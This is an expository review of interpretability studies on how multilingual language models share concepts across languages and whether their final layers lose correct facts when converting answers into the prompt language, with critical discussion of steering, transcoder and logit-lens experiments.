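The steering result has another possible explanation. A steering vector is estimated from a small number of sentences, and a model that has read far more English than Dutch may represent English sentences with fewer errors. English sentences would then give a more accurate estimate of a direction that is not specific to any language. Dumas and colleagues' gain from averaging over languages makes this plausible, because it suggests that the state for any single language contains errors that the others can correct. To test this, researchers could build a steering vector from several languages other than English and see whether it works as well as the English one. The advantage of English may also be modest.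 Schut and colleagues note that Wu and colleagues found English steering only comparable to, or slightly better than, steering in the target language.

Some of the disagreement comes from differences in the tasks. Wendler, Dumas and their colleagues used prompts with only one correct next word, while Schut and colleagues let the models write freely, so many continuations were acceptable. Schut and colleagues also suggest that a model may hold several representations of a concept and not use all of them when it writes.

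The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Wendler and colleagues call the shared concepts biased toward English, and say that English could be seen as a pivot in meaning, though not in vocabulary. This matters for the claim about the final layers because the bias might affect content. If the shared concept of a wedding or a breakfast already carries English-speaking associations, those associations enter the answer before the conversion step begins, and the final layers are not their source. Wendler's and Dumas's groups both raise the possibility that biases spread through the shared representation, but their single-word experiments didn't test it.

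### How much do languages share?

The states for different languages differ even where they are most similar. Schut and colleagues found that steering vectors for the same concept in different languages pointed in fairly similar directions, particularly in the early middle layers, but that part of the remaining difference came from the language itself. This fits both the sum of a concept part and a language part in the averaging experiment and Martins and Dunn's finding that languages stayed distinguishable throughout a small Llama model.

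Grammar also seems to be partly shared. Schut and colleagues cite work by Brinkmann and colleagues that found shared representations of grammatical concepts in Llama and Aya models. Grammar could be shared even though articles and prepositions rarely appear in English in the lens. Many grammatical words have no exact counterpart in another language, and a model could represent "definite article" in a shared form that is never close to the English token "the".

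*What, Where, and How* (Wilam, 2026) summarises further research suggesting that models use the same circuits for grammatical processes that languages share and separate components for those found in only one language. This research also suggests that language-specific neurons cluster in the lowest and highest layers. In Wilam's own experiments, on programming languages, the clearest signal for a programming construct came at layers 17 to 19 in one model and at layers 6 and 7 in another of about the same size, so "the middle layers" is only an approximate location.

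The best causal evidence for statement (a) also comes from the kind of content that languages are most likely to share. Dumas and colleagues used simple concepts, such as books and lemons, and for the definitions they used a list of 200 things that are easy to picture. They did not test concepts tied to one language. Their example of such a concept is the German "Waldeinsamkeit", the feeling of solitude and closeness to nature when alone in the woods. Many cultural references are more like Waldeinsamkeit than like everyday objects, so a shared representation of everyday objects is weak evidence that languages also share representations of those references.

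## How do the final layers turn a shared concept into words of one language?

Suppose the middle layers represent Canada's capital in much the same form whether the question is in English or Chinese. The vocabulary contains tokens for Ottawa in both languages, so to answer in Chinese, the model has to raise the scores of Chinese tokens above those of English ones. According to statement (b), this happens in the final layers. This step can also change the answer, as statement (c) requires, only if it raises some Chinese tokens' scores more than others.

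### Three parts of a score

As an invented example, split the score of each token into three terms:

$$z_{c,\ell}=m_c+g_\ell+b_{c,\ell}$$

Here $m_c$ measures how well answer $c$ matches the concept in the residual stream, and $g_\ell$ measures how well the token's language $\ell$ matches the language of the reply. The last term, $b_{c,\ell}$, is a bonus or penalty specific to answer $c$ in language $\ell$. In a first example, the question is in Chinese, the concept match is 3 for Ottawa and 2 for Toronto, every Chinese token has a language match of 4, and the answer-specific terms are zero.

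| Token | Concept match | Language match | Score | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ottawa (English) | 3 | 0 | 3 | 1.3% |
| Toronto (English) | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0.5% |
| Ottawa (Chinese) | 3 | 4 | 7 | 71.8% |
| Toronto (Chinese) | 2 | 4 | 6 | 26.4% |

The language match has made a Chinese answer almost certain. But among the Chinese tokens, Ottawa leads Toronto by 73 to 27, exactly as it does among the English ones. This holds for a language match of any size, because the term appears in every Chinese score and cancels:

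$$P(c\mid \ell)=\frac{e^{m_c+g_\ell+b_{c,\ell}}}{\sum_{c'}e^{m_{c'}+g_\ell+b_{c',\ell}}}=\frac{e^{m_c+b_{c,\ell}}}{\sum_{c'}e^{m_{c'}+b_{c',\ell}}}$$

If Ottawa has an answer-specific term of −0.5 in Chinese and Toronto has one of +1, their scores before the language match become 2.5 and 3. Ottawa's share of the probability between the two then falls from 73% to 38%. Such terms could exist if, for example, Chinese training text mentioned Toronto far more often than Ottawa. Statement (c) holds only if terms like these exist and the final layers produce them. A failure of recall would instead show up in the concept match.

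The formula leaves out the fact that Llama models, like many others, rescale the residual stream to a standard size just before the unembedding, so a very strong push towards Chinese shrinks all other differences. If it halved the logit gap between the two cities, Ottawa's share relative to Toronto would fall from 73% to 62%. The model would still choose Ottawa at temperature zero, but sampling would produce Toronto more often.

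The formula separates changes in language from changes in content, but it isn't a theory of how models work, because it fits any table of scores. Most experiments on the final layers have measured only changes in language.

### Which layers are language-specific?

In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025), Harrasse, Draye and colleagues trained their own models so they could control the mix of languages. They trained four 12-layer models, each with about 178 million parameters, on web text in English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese. English made up 90, 70, 50 or 20% of the text, and the other languages shared the rest equally. A fifth model was trained without any English. The researchers also trained four-layer models on translated short stories, and examined Llama-3.2-1B for comparison.

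A cross-layer transcoder is a second network that learns to imitate the perceptrons of the first in a more readable form. In each layer $\ell$, it turns the residual stream $h_\ell$ into a long list of features $z_\ell$, and training pushes most of them to zero for any given token. It then predicts the output of the perceptron in layer $\ell'$ from the features of that layer and all earlier ones:

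$$z_\ell=\mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\ell}_{\text{enc}}h_\ell+b^{\ell}_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat m_{\ell'}=\sum_{\ell\le\ell'}W^{\ell\to\ell'}_{\text{dec}}z_\ell+b^{\ell'}_{\text{dec}}$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Because a feature can contribute to several later layers, researchers can follow its influence through the network without matching up copies of it in each layer.

To find out how multilingual a feature is, Harrasse and colleagues took short passages, equally many per language, and counted the passages $A_l(f)$ in language $l$ that activated feature $f$ at least once. They then calculated the entropy of these counts:

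$$p_l(f)=\frac{A_l(f)}{\sum_{l'}A_{l'}(f)},\qquad H(f)=-\sum_{l=1}^{5}p_l(f)\log p_l(f)$$

They scaled the result to lie between 0 and 1. A feature that responds only to French scores 0, and one that responds equally often to all five languages scores 1. A feature split evenly between French and German scores 0.43. A layer's score is the average of its features' scores, weighted toward the features that are active more often.

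In all the 12-layer models, the score was low in the first layers, rose sharply in the middle and fell again towards the output. The model without English peaked in layers 5 and 6. Llama-3.2-1B showed a similar rise and fall, apart from a jump in its last layer that may come from faint features with little effect. In the four-layer models, the score stayed roughly the same across layers. Harrasse and colleagues suggest that the pattern appears only in models above a certain size, but the small models were also trained on different text, which could explain the difference.

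A feature with a high score doesn't necessarily represent a shared concept, since a comma or a name with the same spelling could also activate it in several languages. The researchers therefore traced which features raised the score of the predicted token for particular prompts. For "Winter, spring, summer, and autumn are the four" and its translations, they found dense groups of features in the middle layers shared by several languages. For "It was a piece", which should continue with "of", the groups were mostly specific to English. This fits Schut and colleagues' finding that function words rarely appear in English first. A conversion step from concept to word therefore describes how models produce nouns and verbs better than it describes how they produce prepositions.

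The same phases appeared when Llama-3.2-1B completed "The best dish is" in several languages and named foods suited to each language. This pattern alone doesn't show in which phase the model chose the dish. The traces are also incomplete, because the transcoders reproduced only somewhat more than 70% of the variation in the perceptrons' output. The tracing method also treats attention patterns as fixed, so it can't explain them.

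*LinguaMap* (Tamo, Carlander-Reuterfelt and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in larger models using a different measure. It compared the average internal state for an exam question in English with the state for the same question in five other languages. In BLOOM-7.1B, the similarity was 0.97 to 0.99 in the middle layers, but between layers 24 and 30 it fell as low as 0.36 for Arabic and 0.42 for Hindi. In Qwen-3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, the states stayed close from layer 6 to layer 55 and then drifted apart only slightly. Logit lens predictions also began to shift towards the target language around layer 55. High similarity is hard to interpret without a baseline of unrelated questions, but BLOOM's steep fall near the output is strong evidence that its last layers handle languages differently.

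### What sets the output language?

Near the output of their models, Harrasse and colleagues found a few features that were active on 50 to 100% of the tokens in one language. Such a feature seems to mark the text as German, say, and to raise the scores of German tokens, since it is active too often to stand for a particular word. The traces show that these features draw directly on features in the early layers and on the tokens' vectors. So the early layers detect the language of the prompt, the residual stream carries this information past the shared concepts, and the late features use it to favour that language's tokens.

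The language features were often inactive at the start of a passage, where the first words could be French, German or English. English, the dominant training language, had fewer of them, perhaps because the model outputs English by default and needs fewer features to produce it. The paper also reports that the language-specific features of different languages overlap by 77 to 89%, which is hard to reconcile with its definition. A feature counts as French only if at least half of the passages that activate it are French, so French and German could share a feature only if each supplied exactly half of those passages.

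To test whether the features control the output language, the researchers set the late features for one language to zero and added those for another, using values from the translated prompt. This moved the right word in the new language much higher in the ranking, but usually not to the top unless they changed more features or searched for the right strength.

In the invented example, changing the language match alone would have been enough to produce the right Chinese word. In the experiment, the swap often fell short, and there are two possible reasons. The transcoder may have missed part of the language signal, since it only approximates the perceptrons' output. Or the late layers may also contain features that help particular words in particular languages, which would be the kind of answer-specific term that statement (c) requires. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

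Zhong, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Language Lives in Sparse Dimensions*, looked for the switch in the residual stream. They fed Llama 2 about 50 sentences in one language and compared the average state in a middle layer with the average state after the last layer. Most of the numbers in the vector changed little, but a small set changed sharply. For each language, they kept the 400 positions that changed most, out of 4,096 in the 7B model and 5,120 in the 13B model.

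They then asked the models to translate an English sentence into "a target language" without naming one. At a single layer, they replaced the values at the 400 positions with the average final-layer values for the language they wanted, multiplied by an adjustable factor. The 7B model wrote in that language in 91.1% of cases, the 13B model in 96.9%, and Aya-23-8B in 55.6%. In the 7B model, replacing about 100 positions produced most of the effect.

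Few of these positions belong to one language alone. Chinese and Japanese shared 193 of their 400 positions, and French and Spanish shared 152, while two random sets of 400 would share about 39. A position may therefore represent something broader than a single language, such as a script or a language family, and the combination of values across positions would determine which language the model produces.

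Earlier researchers looked for the switch in neurons, the units inside the perceptrons. In 2024, Tang and colleagues selected neurons that were active mainly in one language and turned them on or off, while Kojima and colleagues selected neurons whose activity predicted the language and fixed their values. When Zhong and colleagues ran both methods on Llama 2 13B, the model wrote in the intended language in 53.9% of cases with Tang's method and 47.4% with Kojima's.

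In both Llama 2 models, overwriting the 400 positions worked best at layer 19, a little more than halfway through the smaller model and just under halfway through the larger one. Dumas and colleagues found that an even earlier patch in Llama 2 7B, from layers 12 to 16, transferred the output language. So the final layers convert the concept into words of one language, but they seem to use a signal that reached the last token well before those layers.

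### Does a change of language leave the content alone?

Zhong and colleagues also measured translation quality with BLEU, which scores a text from 0 to 100 by how many short word sequences it shares with a reference translation. Interventions in later layers needed more strength, and BLEU tended to fall as the strength rose. In one example, Llama 2 7B translated a question about why people might prefer a small local shop to a large chain store "even if the prices are higher". At a strength of 0.5 it left out the clause about prices, at 0.7 it translated the sentence well, and at 0.9 it translated "chain" literally instead of using the normal Chinese term for a chain store.

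These mistakes change the content, but they are weak evidence about the conversion step in an undisturbed model. They depend on how strong the crude intervention is, which suggests that it caused at least some of them.

Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so Zwirner, Hu and colleagues tried a narrower intervention in *Improving SAE-based Language Steering with Prompting in Large Language Models*, which appeared in March 2026 without peer review. They steered Llama 3.1 8B with a single language feature from a sparse autoencoder, which resembles a transcoder but reconstructs the internal state itself. On a translation task like the one above, 97% of the steered outputs were in German when German was the target, but their BLEU score was 18.3, compared with 37.6 when the prompt simply named the language. For Japanese, the score was 8.2 with steering and 24.1 with prompting.

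A lower BLEU score can reflect clumsy wording as well as wrong content, so the second task is more informative. The model read a passage and a question in English and had to answer in German, Spanish or Chinese. GPT-4 judged whether the answers were right. Among answers in the intended language, accuracy with steering was 71% for German, 55% for Spanish and 58% for Chinese. With an instruction in the prompt instead, it was 75%, 62% and 65%, respectively.

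Accuracy is lower with steering in all three languages, but this could be due to chance. Each language had only 100 questions, and the instruction produced a Spanish answer to 29 of them, so 62% of those is 18 right answers. The two percentages also come from different sets of questions. The passage contained the answer, so the task hardly tests how steering affects facts the model has to recall.

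### Training only the last layers

Researchers can retrain only the final layers instead of intervening during a run. Tamo and colleagues did this because Qwen-3-32B often gave the right answer in the wrong language. When the instructions were in English and the exam question was in another language, the model got 60.5% of the questions right but replied in the language of the question only 8.4% of the time.

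Researchers retrained the last layer of BLOOM-7.1B and the last two or three layers of Qwen-3-32B (the paper gives both numbers), which they report as 3 to 5% of the parameters. The training examples were business questions in Spanish, French, Arabic, Hindi and Japanese, with reasoning and correct answers in the same language as the question. After retraining, the models used the intended language over 98% of the time on average in every test except one, where Qwen reached 97.6%. Retraining the whole network worked about as well in most tests.

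According to the paper's abstract, this did not reduce task accuracy. Qwen's scores rose sharply in some languages and fell sharply in others. The mathematics test consists of school problems. In the reading test, the model answers questions from a given passage, and its answers are scored by their word overlap with the right answer.

| Test and language | Intended language, before → after (%) | Task score, before → after (%) |
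|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, English | 100 → 99.6 | 66.0 → 95.6 |
| Mathematics, French | 31.1 → 98.0 | 72.8 → 84.8 |
| Mathematics, Japanese | 65.6 → 100 | 61.0 → 80.0 |
| Reading, Spanish | 41.7 → 100 | 56.2 → 62.1 |
| Reading, Arabic | 97.1 → 99.9 | 65.0 → 65.2 |
| Reading, Hindi | 85.5 → 100 | 29.5 → 17.1 |

Qwen already answered the English mathematics problems in English every time, so better control of the language can't explain a gain of almost 30 points. The training must have taught the last layers something else as well, perhaps to write out the reasoning in a format that suits the test. In Hindi, the reading score fell by more than a third while control of the language improved. Changing only the last few layers can alter the answers, but the experiment doesn't show that those layers altered them differently for different languages before the training.

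Freezing the earlier layers also keeps their states the same only until the retrained layers pick a different first token. Every layer then processes that token when the model computes the next one. If Qwen now reasons in French where it used to reason in English, its middle layers process different text. Tamo and colleagues checked that the middle layers were as similar across languages as before, but for an identical prompt this result was almost certain, because those layers had not changed.

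They also retrained a random selection of layers as a control. Task scores dropped almost to zero, although Qwen used the intended language in 97.9% of cases on one version of the reading test. The low scores make this control a poor comparison for accuracy, but the language result suggests that layers other than the last few can also change the output language.

Rahmati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025), in *CoCo-CoLa*, separate language from content more directly. They trained Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters to answer factual questions from memory, in one of seven languages at a time. For questions whose right answer differs between English and language $L$, their ratio is:

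$$\text{CoCo-CoLa}(L)=\frac{\text{right answers in }L}{\text{right answers in }L+\text{right answers in English}}$$

If a model answers 50 of 100 French questions correctly, 10 in French and 40 in English, the ratio (the share of correct answers given in French) is 20%. Its cumulative accuracy, which accepts either language, is 50%. On French questions, the 1B model had a ratio of 13.5% after training in English and 88.6% after training in French. Its cumulative accuracy was 52.7% after training in English and 55.7% after training in French. The model answered about as many questions correctly either way, but mostly in the language it was trained in.

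Rahmati and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of training teach the task equally well. Across the 18 combinations of model and language, the median difference in cumulative accuracy is about four points, and each kind of training does better in half of them. But the largest difference, for the 8B model on Portuguese questions, is 18 points in favour of training in English. Even equal cumulative accuracy would not prove that the models get the same questions right.

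Next, they took the models trained in English and gave them further training in another language, but only in some of the layers. These are the resulting CoCo-CoLa ratios:

| Model and language | English training only (%) | Earlier layers retrained (%) | Later layers retrained (%) | Whole model trained in the language (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, French | 13.5 | 50.2 | 78.7 | 88.6 |
| 1B, German | 10.5 | 31.8 | 76.7 | 91.0 |
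| 1B, Hindi | 13.3 | 58.5 | 92.7 | 90.8 |
| 8B, French | 12.3 | 78.9 | 87.8 | 87.5 |
| 8B, German | 11.0 | 81.9 | 88.7 | 87.2 |
| 8B, Hindi | 10.7 | 67.1 | 96.1 | 90.7 |

In the 1B model, retraining the last 6 of 16 layers worked much better than retraining the first 10. Accuracy in the target language also came close to that of a model trained entirely in that language, which suggests that the earlier layers already supplied most of what the answers required. In the 8B model, the later layers make up half the network, and retraining them beat retraining the earlier half by only seven to nine points for French and German. Changes to the earlier layers probably strengthen the language signal that the later layers use. These results support a special role for the later part of the network, but they don't show that this role is limited to the last few layers.

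### Weak late features

These methods work on the output language as a whole, so they can't show whether the final layers favour particular answers. Harrasse and colleagues came closer when they examined why their models did worse outside English, even with equal amounts of training text. They trained a model further on Arabic, Chinese or German and compared its features before and after. Features in the late layers changed most. In the last layer, the features that had changed most were stronger than before and now raised the probability of tokens in the new training language. The researchers infer that weak late features had contributed to the worse performance in those languages.

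If a weak feature supports all German tokens equally, the model may switch to English more often, but its choice between German answers stays the same. Only a weakness that affects some German answers more than others would be evidence for statement (c), and the comparison doesn't distinguish between these two kinds of weakness. Further training on German text also improves spelling, grammar and word choice, so the layers that change most may not be the ones that caused wrong answers.

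Some failures seem to arise before the model converts a concept into words. The model trained on 90% English couldn't complete the Arabic version of 'The opposite of "men" is'. In languages where it succeeded, a group of features for men and women raised the score of "women", while a competing group copied "men" from the prompt. The first group was missing in Arabic. When the researchers added it and weakened the copying group, the model produced the right Arabic word. They had to search for strengths that worked, so the test doesn't show how the model normally operates. But the model could express the concept in Arabic once it was strong enough, which suggests that this failure arose before the conversion step.

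Arabic also had a disadvantage at the start of the network. Although the tokenizer was trained on equal amounts of each language, it split Arabic words into 1.97 tokens on average and English words into 1.53. Many of the Arabic fragments had no meaning of their own, so the first few layers had to reassemble them. Harrasse and colleagues attribute one failure to this splitting, in which the model with only 20% English couldn't complete "Football, cycling, baseball are all" in Arabic. Strengthening the features for sports corrected the answer. Their case studies don't measure what share of the Arabic errors comes from split words, missing concepts or weak late features.

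## Are correct facts lost in the final layers?

In the Ottawa case, LLaMA2-7B seems to have retrieved the right city and then output another one. Wang and colleagues see this late step as the main point where a model's factual answers start to differ between languages. *Paths Not Taken* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examined a newer Llama model and found the right English answer inside it for only about a fifth of its wrong answers. Both groups read the middle layers with the logit lens and then tried to repair the late step, so their results bear directly on statement (c).

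### When does the wrong answer appear?

Wang and colleagues tested models that only predict what comes next, so they needed questions with the answer at the end. Many of the questions in Qi and colleagues' earlier collection had the answer in the middle of a sentence. Wang and colleagues rewrote each one as a question followed by "The answer is:" and named the new set KLAR. It covers 2,619 facts in 17 languages and 20 relations, such as capitals, religions and places of birth. The number of facts per relation varies widely, with 602 about official languages and 35 about places of birth.

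They tested LLaMA2-7B in 12 of these languages and BLOOM-560M, which has 560 million parameters, in seven. To see what the models were working on at each depth, they compared internal states at the last token for three types of question pair:

| What the two questions share | Example | States diverge in LLaMA2 | States diverge in BLOOM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the general form | Canada's capital, Spain's official language | about layer 9 | about layer 9 |
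| The relation | Canada's capital, Spain's capital | layer 12 | layer 15 |
| The whole fact | Canada's capital, in two languages | layer 28 | layer 19 |

The models seem to process the relation first, then the answer, and the language last. LLaMA2-7B has 32 layers and BLOOM-560M has 24, which leaves four or five layers for converting the answer into the prompt language. The comparison also provides the baseline of unrelated questions that Tamo and colleagues' similarity scores lacked. The logit lens showed a change at the same layers, after which the English form of the right answer fell in the ranking while the form in the prompt language kept rising.

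Wang and colleagues also looked at facts that a model got right in English but wrong in another language. On average, the right answer rose through the middle layers much as it did when the model answered correctly, and the wrong answer overtook it only near the end. For example, when LLaMA2 answered a Chinese question about the capital of West Germany, the right city was the top English token before a wrong city in Chinese overtook it.

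Some of this pattern would appear whatever the cause, because the model's final answer must rank first by the last layer, even when it is wrong, and all Chinese tokens tend to rise late. But a language match that lifts every Chinese token equally can't explain why the Chinese "Toronto" ranks above the Chinese "Ottawa" after the English "Ottawa" has ranked first. Something must have favoured "Toronto" among the Chinese tokens, as statement (c) requires.

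The error need not come from a bad translation. The final layers might add an association between Canada and Toronto that the model learned from Chinese text, which would be a late failure of recall. The rankings look the same in both cases.

Layer-by-layer rankings of the first token also don't capture errors that begin later in the answer. When BLOOM placed the Vinson Massif in South America, its first token was correct but its second was wrong. The model runs its whole computation again for each new token, so a ranking for the first can't show where an error in the second arose. Any name that the model splits into several tokens can go wrong this way. Wang and colleagues therefore judged complete answers when they measured accuracy.

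### Skipping the last layers

If the final layers spoil good answers, then replacing them with something simpler should help. Wang and colleagues replaced them with a linear function, which predicts the final state $h_N$ from the state $h_n$ after an earlier layer:

$$h_N\approx W h_n+b,\qquad W=\beta\,\overline{J},\qquad b=\overline{h_N-J h_n}$$

$J$ is a table of slopes that shows how much each number in the final state changes when one number in the earlier state changes slightly. The bars stand for averages over questions the model answered correctly.

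As an invented example, suppose each state is a single number. For one question, the final layers turn 2 into 5 with a slope of 1.2, and for another, they turn 4 into 7 with a slope of 0.8. The average slope is 1. Subtracting the slope times the input from each output leaves 2.6 and 3.8, and $b$ is their average, 3.2. If $\beta$ is 1, the shortcut turns a new state of 3 into 3 + 3.2 = 6.2.

The factor $\beta$ is needed because the layers rescale their inputs, which makes the average slopes too small. Wang and colleagues tuned $\beta$ for each language, and in LLaMA2 it ranged from 1.00 for Vietnamese to 4.75 for Catalan. They built one shortcut per language from 25 correctly answered questions per relation. Averaging over these questions keeps what the final layers generally do when the model answers correctly and removes what is specific to any one question.

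These are the average accuracies on KLAR, English included:

| Method | LLaMA2-7B, 12 languages (%) | BLOOM-560M, 7 languages (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 71.47 | 43.24 |
| Linear shortcut | 76.08 | 51.67 |
| Fine-tuning on 25 facts per relation and language | 72.26 | 31.73 |
| Translating the question into English and the answer back | 53.88 | 28.03 |
| Translating the top token from an intermediate layer | 13.93 | 15.68 |

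The shortcut beat every alternative, removing a net 16% or so of LLaMA2's errors and 15% of BLOOM's. However, the translation methods are weak baselines. Reading the top token early gave LLaMA2 only 43.05% in English, compared with 81.41% for the full model, even though English required no translation. Translating the question and answer with Google Translate did badly in most languages, but in Chinese it raised LLaMA2 from 53.88% to 60.38%, close to the shortcut's 61.40%.

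The results for English weaken Wang and colleagues' explanation. LLaMA2's middle layers already resemble English, so its English answers should need little conversion and gain little from a shortcut that repairs it. Yet LLaMA2's accuracy rose by 3.7 points in English, compared with an average of 4.7 in the other 11 languages, and the gap between English and the rest shrank only from 10.8 to 9.8 points. In BLOOM, English gained 11.4 points, more than any other language, and the gap grew from 4.2 to 7.7 points. BLOOM's result could still fit the explanation, because BLOOM has no clear latent language and its English answers may need converting too. In LLaMA2, however, most of the shortcut's benefit seems to come from correcting something that also goes wrong in English.

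The shortcut also skips less of the conversion step than its name suggests. Conversion begins at layer 28 in LLaMA2 and layer 19 in BLOOM, but the shortcut starts from layers 30 and 21, after the model's own layers have begun converting. The experiment therefore shows that the last two or three layers harm some answers, not that the conversion step as a whole does.

The size of the gain is also uncertain. Wang and colleagues searched for the starting layer, number of examples and $\beta$ that gave the highest accuracy, and their paper doesn't mention separate questions for the final evaluation. Choosing the best of many settings on the same questions used for the final score inflates that score. With 2,619 questions per language, this inflation probably doesn't account for all of BLOOM's eight-point gain.

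BLOOM's accuracy rose by far the most on continents, from 18.7% to 55.7%, whereas 15 of the 20 relations gained only four to seven points. There are so few continents that 25 examples may cover nearly all of them, and the shortcut may have learned to favour those names. A relation with thousands of possible answers would not benefit in the same way.

### Wrong answers with the right English word inside

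Lu and colleagues investigated what share of a model's wrong answers occur because it loses the correct answer in its final layers, a question Wang and colleagues left open. They wrote 477 facts in each of six languages: English, Chinese, Japanese, Korean, French and Spanish. The facts covered ten relations, such as currencies, religions and the colours of objects. Llama-3.2-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters, correctly answered 21.3% of the 2,385 questions in the five languages other than English.

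Lu and colleagues then applied the logit lens at layer 21 of 28, where the English form of the answer ranked highest on average in successful cases. In 407 of the 1,877 wrong answers (21.7%), the top token at that layer matched the correct English answer. They treat these as failures of translation and the other 1,470 (78.3%) as failures of recall.

The split depends heavily on the choice of layer. Counts in the paper's appendix imply that the share with the right English answer was 12% at layer 20, between 23% and 25% from layer 22 to layer 25, and 51% at layer 26. The jump at layer 26 may be partly an artefact, because Lu and colleagues counted a token as right if it appeared anywhere in the answer, and a short fragment can match by chance. The right English answer was also not the top token at layer 21 for 123 of the 508 questions that the model answered correctly, or about a quarter,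 so its absence doesn't necessarily mean that the model lacked the fact. In some of the failures, the model probably had the answer in a form that the lens missed.

A general inability to translate doesn't explain the late failures. When Lu and colleagues gave the model the right answers in English and asked for translations, it translated 56.1% correctly, compared with the 21.3% it produced when it had to recall the fact. Both tasks depended mainly on the perceptrons in layers 22 to 27, but their patterns of active neurons were only partly alike, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.5. Lu and colleagues concluded that answering a factual question doesn't fully engage the mechanism the model uses to translate on request.

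### Two added vectors

To engage it, they built a steering vector from the average internal states for the two kinds of prompt:

$$\Delta=\bar h_{\text{translation}}-\bar h_{\text{recall}}$$

The vector is an average over all languages and relations, so it is the same for every question. Adding it at the last token in layer 21 raised the conversion rate from 39.56% to 67.74%. The conversion rate is the share of correct English answers at layer 21 that led to a correct final answer.

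Both figures are plain averages across the five languages on test questions, which made up half of the data. Lu and colleagues used separate questions to build the vector and choose the layer, which avoided the problem with the shortcut's evaluation. Chinese accounts for almost half of the rise because its conversion rate went from zero to 67.24%. Without Chinese, the average rises from 49.4% to 67.9%.

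The second vector targets recall. Lu and colleagues gave the model prompts with five worked examples each and averaged its internal states at the last token. They doubled this average and added it in layer 3, early in the model's processing of a question without examples, to try to produce the effect the examples would have had. This vector also contains no information about any particular fact, language or relation.

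The next table shows final accuracy on the test questions:

| Prompt language | No vector (%) | Translation vector (%) | Recall vector (%) | Both (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 2.4 | 24.7 | 36.3 | 41.8 |
| Japanese | 6.5 | 19.5 | 31.5 | 33.9 |
| Korean | 10.5 | 24.2 | 29.0 | 29.0 |
| French | 46.4 | 47.2 | 46.0 | 48.4 |
| Spanish | 36.2 | 41.2 | 54.0 | 52.8 |
| Five-language average, as reported | 20.1 | 31.5 | 39.4 | 41.2 |
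| English | 61.3 | 58.9 | 72.2 | 63.7 |

Using both vectors doubled accuracy in the five languages. The recall vector alone added 19 points to the average, and combining it with the translation vector added only two more. Neither vector made much difference in French. If most facts were lost in the late step, the translation vector should have helped more than the recall vector.

The vectors are also less effective than ordinary methods. Five worked examples in the prompt helped more than the vector built from such examples, and fine-tuning gave higher overall accuracy than both vectors together. The vectors are mainly useful for testing the explanation.

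### Why do the two studies weigh the late step so differently?

The difference arises partly because the two papers count different errors. Suppose a model gives 100 wrong answers in Chinese, and in 20 of them it loses the correct answer in the final layers. In 40 others, it doesn't know the fact and gets it wrong in English too. Lu and colleagues would count the late errors as 20 out of 100. Wang and colleagues would leave out the 40 facts that the model also gets wrong in English, so the same 20 errors would make up a third of the remaining 60. Leaving them out is sensible for studying disagreement between languages, but the result reveals little about wrong answers in general. The exclusion matters in practice because Llama-3.2-3B got 39% of the English test questions wrong.

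Wang and colleagues don't report what share of errors arises in the late layers, even among the errors they selected. They show average rankings and individual examples, but an average can include many cases in which the right answer never ranked high.

The studies also used different models and languages. Wang and colleagues tested LLaMA2-7B, which has more than twice as many parameters as Llama-3.2-3B, in English and 11 other languages, 7 of them European. Chinese, Japanese and Korean had the lowest conversion rates of the five languages Lu and colleagues tested.

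The form of the question may matter more than any of this. LLaMA2 correctly answered 53.9% of the Chinese questions in KLAR, whereas Llama-3.2-3B correctly answered 2.4% of Lu and colleagues' Chinese test questions. KLAR's prompts end with "The answer is:", but Lu and colleagues used unfinished statements such as "The official language in Canada is". A Chinese question has the same word order as a statement, with the question word where the answer would go, so the unfinished statement can naturally continue with "what?".

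Lu and colleagues mention that the top token in the late layers was often a meaningless one, such as "WHAT", before they added the translation vector. Perhaps the model was sometimes about to complete a question instead of answering it. That would explain why a vector from translation prompts, which always call for an answer, helped so much in Chinese and so little in French. It would also mean that some of the 21.7% are errors in following the task rather than lost facts.

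### What does a successful repair prove?

Neither the translation vector nor the recall vector contains the answer to any question, so when adding one of them makes the model answer correctly, the fact must have come from the model itself. Missing knowledge therefore can't explain the errors that the vectors corrected. This is stronger evidence than a logit-lens reading because it shows that the model's layers could use the information.

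Adding a vector in layer 21 doesn't show where the original failure began, because the vector may be making up for a signal that should have arrived from layer 5. Qian and Scherrer make the same point about their patching experiments, which identify what information is available at a state but not necessarily where the model computed it.

Lu and colleagues' own results show that a low conversion rate can have an early cause. The recall vector acts in layer 3, far from the conversion step, yet it raised the conversion rate to 61.07%, close to the 67.74% that the translation vector achieved. In Chinese, it raised the rate from zero to 59%. The translation vector also affected more than conversion. With it, the right English answer was the top token at layer 21 for 24.2% of the Japanese questions, up from 11.7%. The conversion rates with and without the translation vector therefore describe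 different sets of questions, and part of the improvement came from something other than better translation.

English is again a useful control. The translation vector slightly lowered English accuracy, which would be expected if it mainly strengthens the step into other languages. It is therefore a more specific fix than Wang and colleagues' shortcut, which also helped in English. The recall vector raised English accuracy by 11 points, so it seems to help the model answer factual questions in any language.

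Models probably do lose some correct facts in their final layers. The shortcut corrected answers by changing only the last few layers, and the translation vector worked on questions that Lu and colleagues had not used to build it. But none of these experiments measures how many facts a model loses because its final layers favour the wrong answer in one language. The 21.7% figure applies to one small model at one layer and could be too high or too low.

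### The translation barrier

A third group, Bafna, Li and colleagues (2025), estimated a much higher share of late failures, on a task that involves no factual recall. Their paper, *The Translation Barrier Hypothesis*, proposes that a model first solves a task in a form that depends little on the output language and then translates the result. It attributes much of the poor quality in languages with little training data to this translation step.

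They tested this on single words. The prompt, always with English instructions, asked for a translation of a Spanish, Hindi or Telugu word into one of 36 languages, which makes 108 pairs. The 400 words were nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs in equal numbers. They used Aya-23-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and read the last ten layers of each with the logit lens. If a layer before the last one yielded a correct word in any language except that of the source word, they counted the concept as found. Their measure is the share of failures in which the model found the concept but didn't produce the word:

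$$\text{TLP}=\frac{\text{words right at an earlier layer}-\text{words right at the end}}{\text{words wrong at the end}}$$

If a model has the concept for 300 of the 400 words but produces only 160 correctly, it fails on 240 words. It had the concept for 140 of those, so its translation loss is 58%. Translation loss averaged 49.6% for Aya and 59.4% for Llama across all language pairs, and was 91.1% for Llama from Spanish to Marathi.

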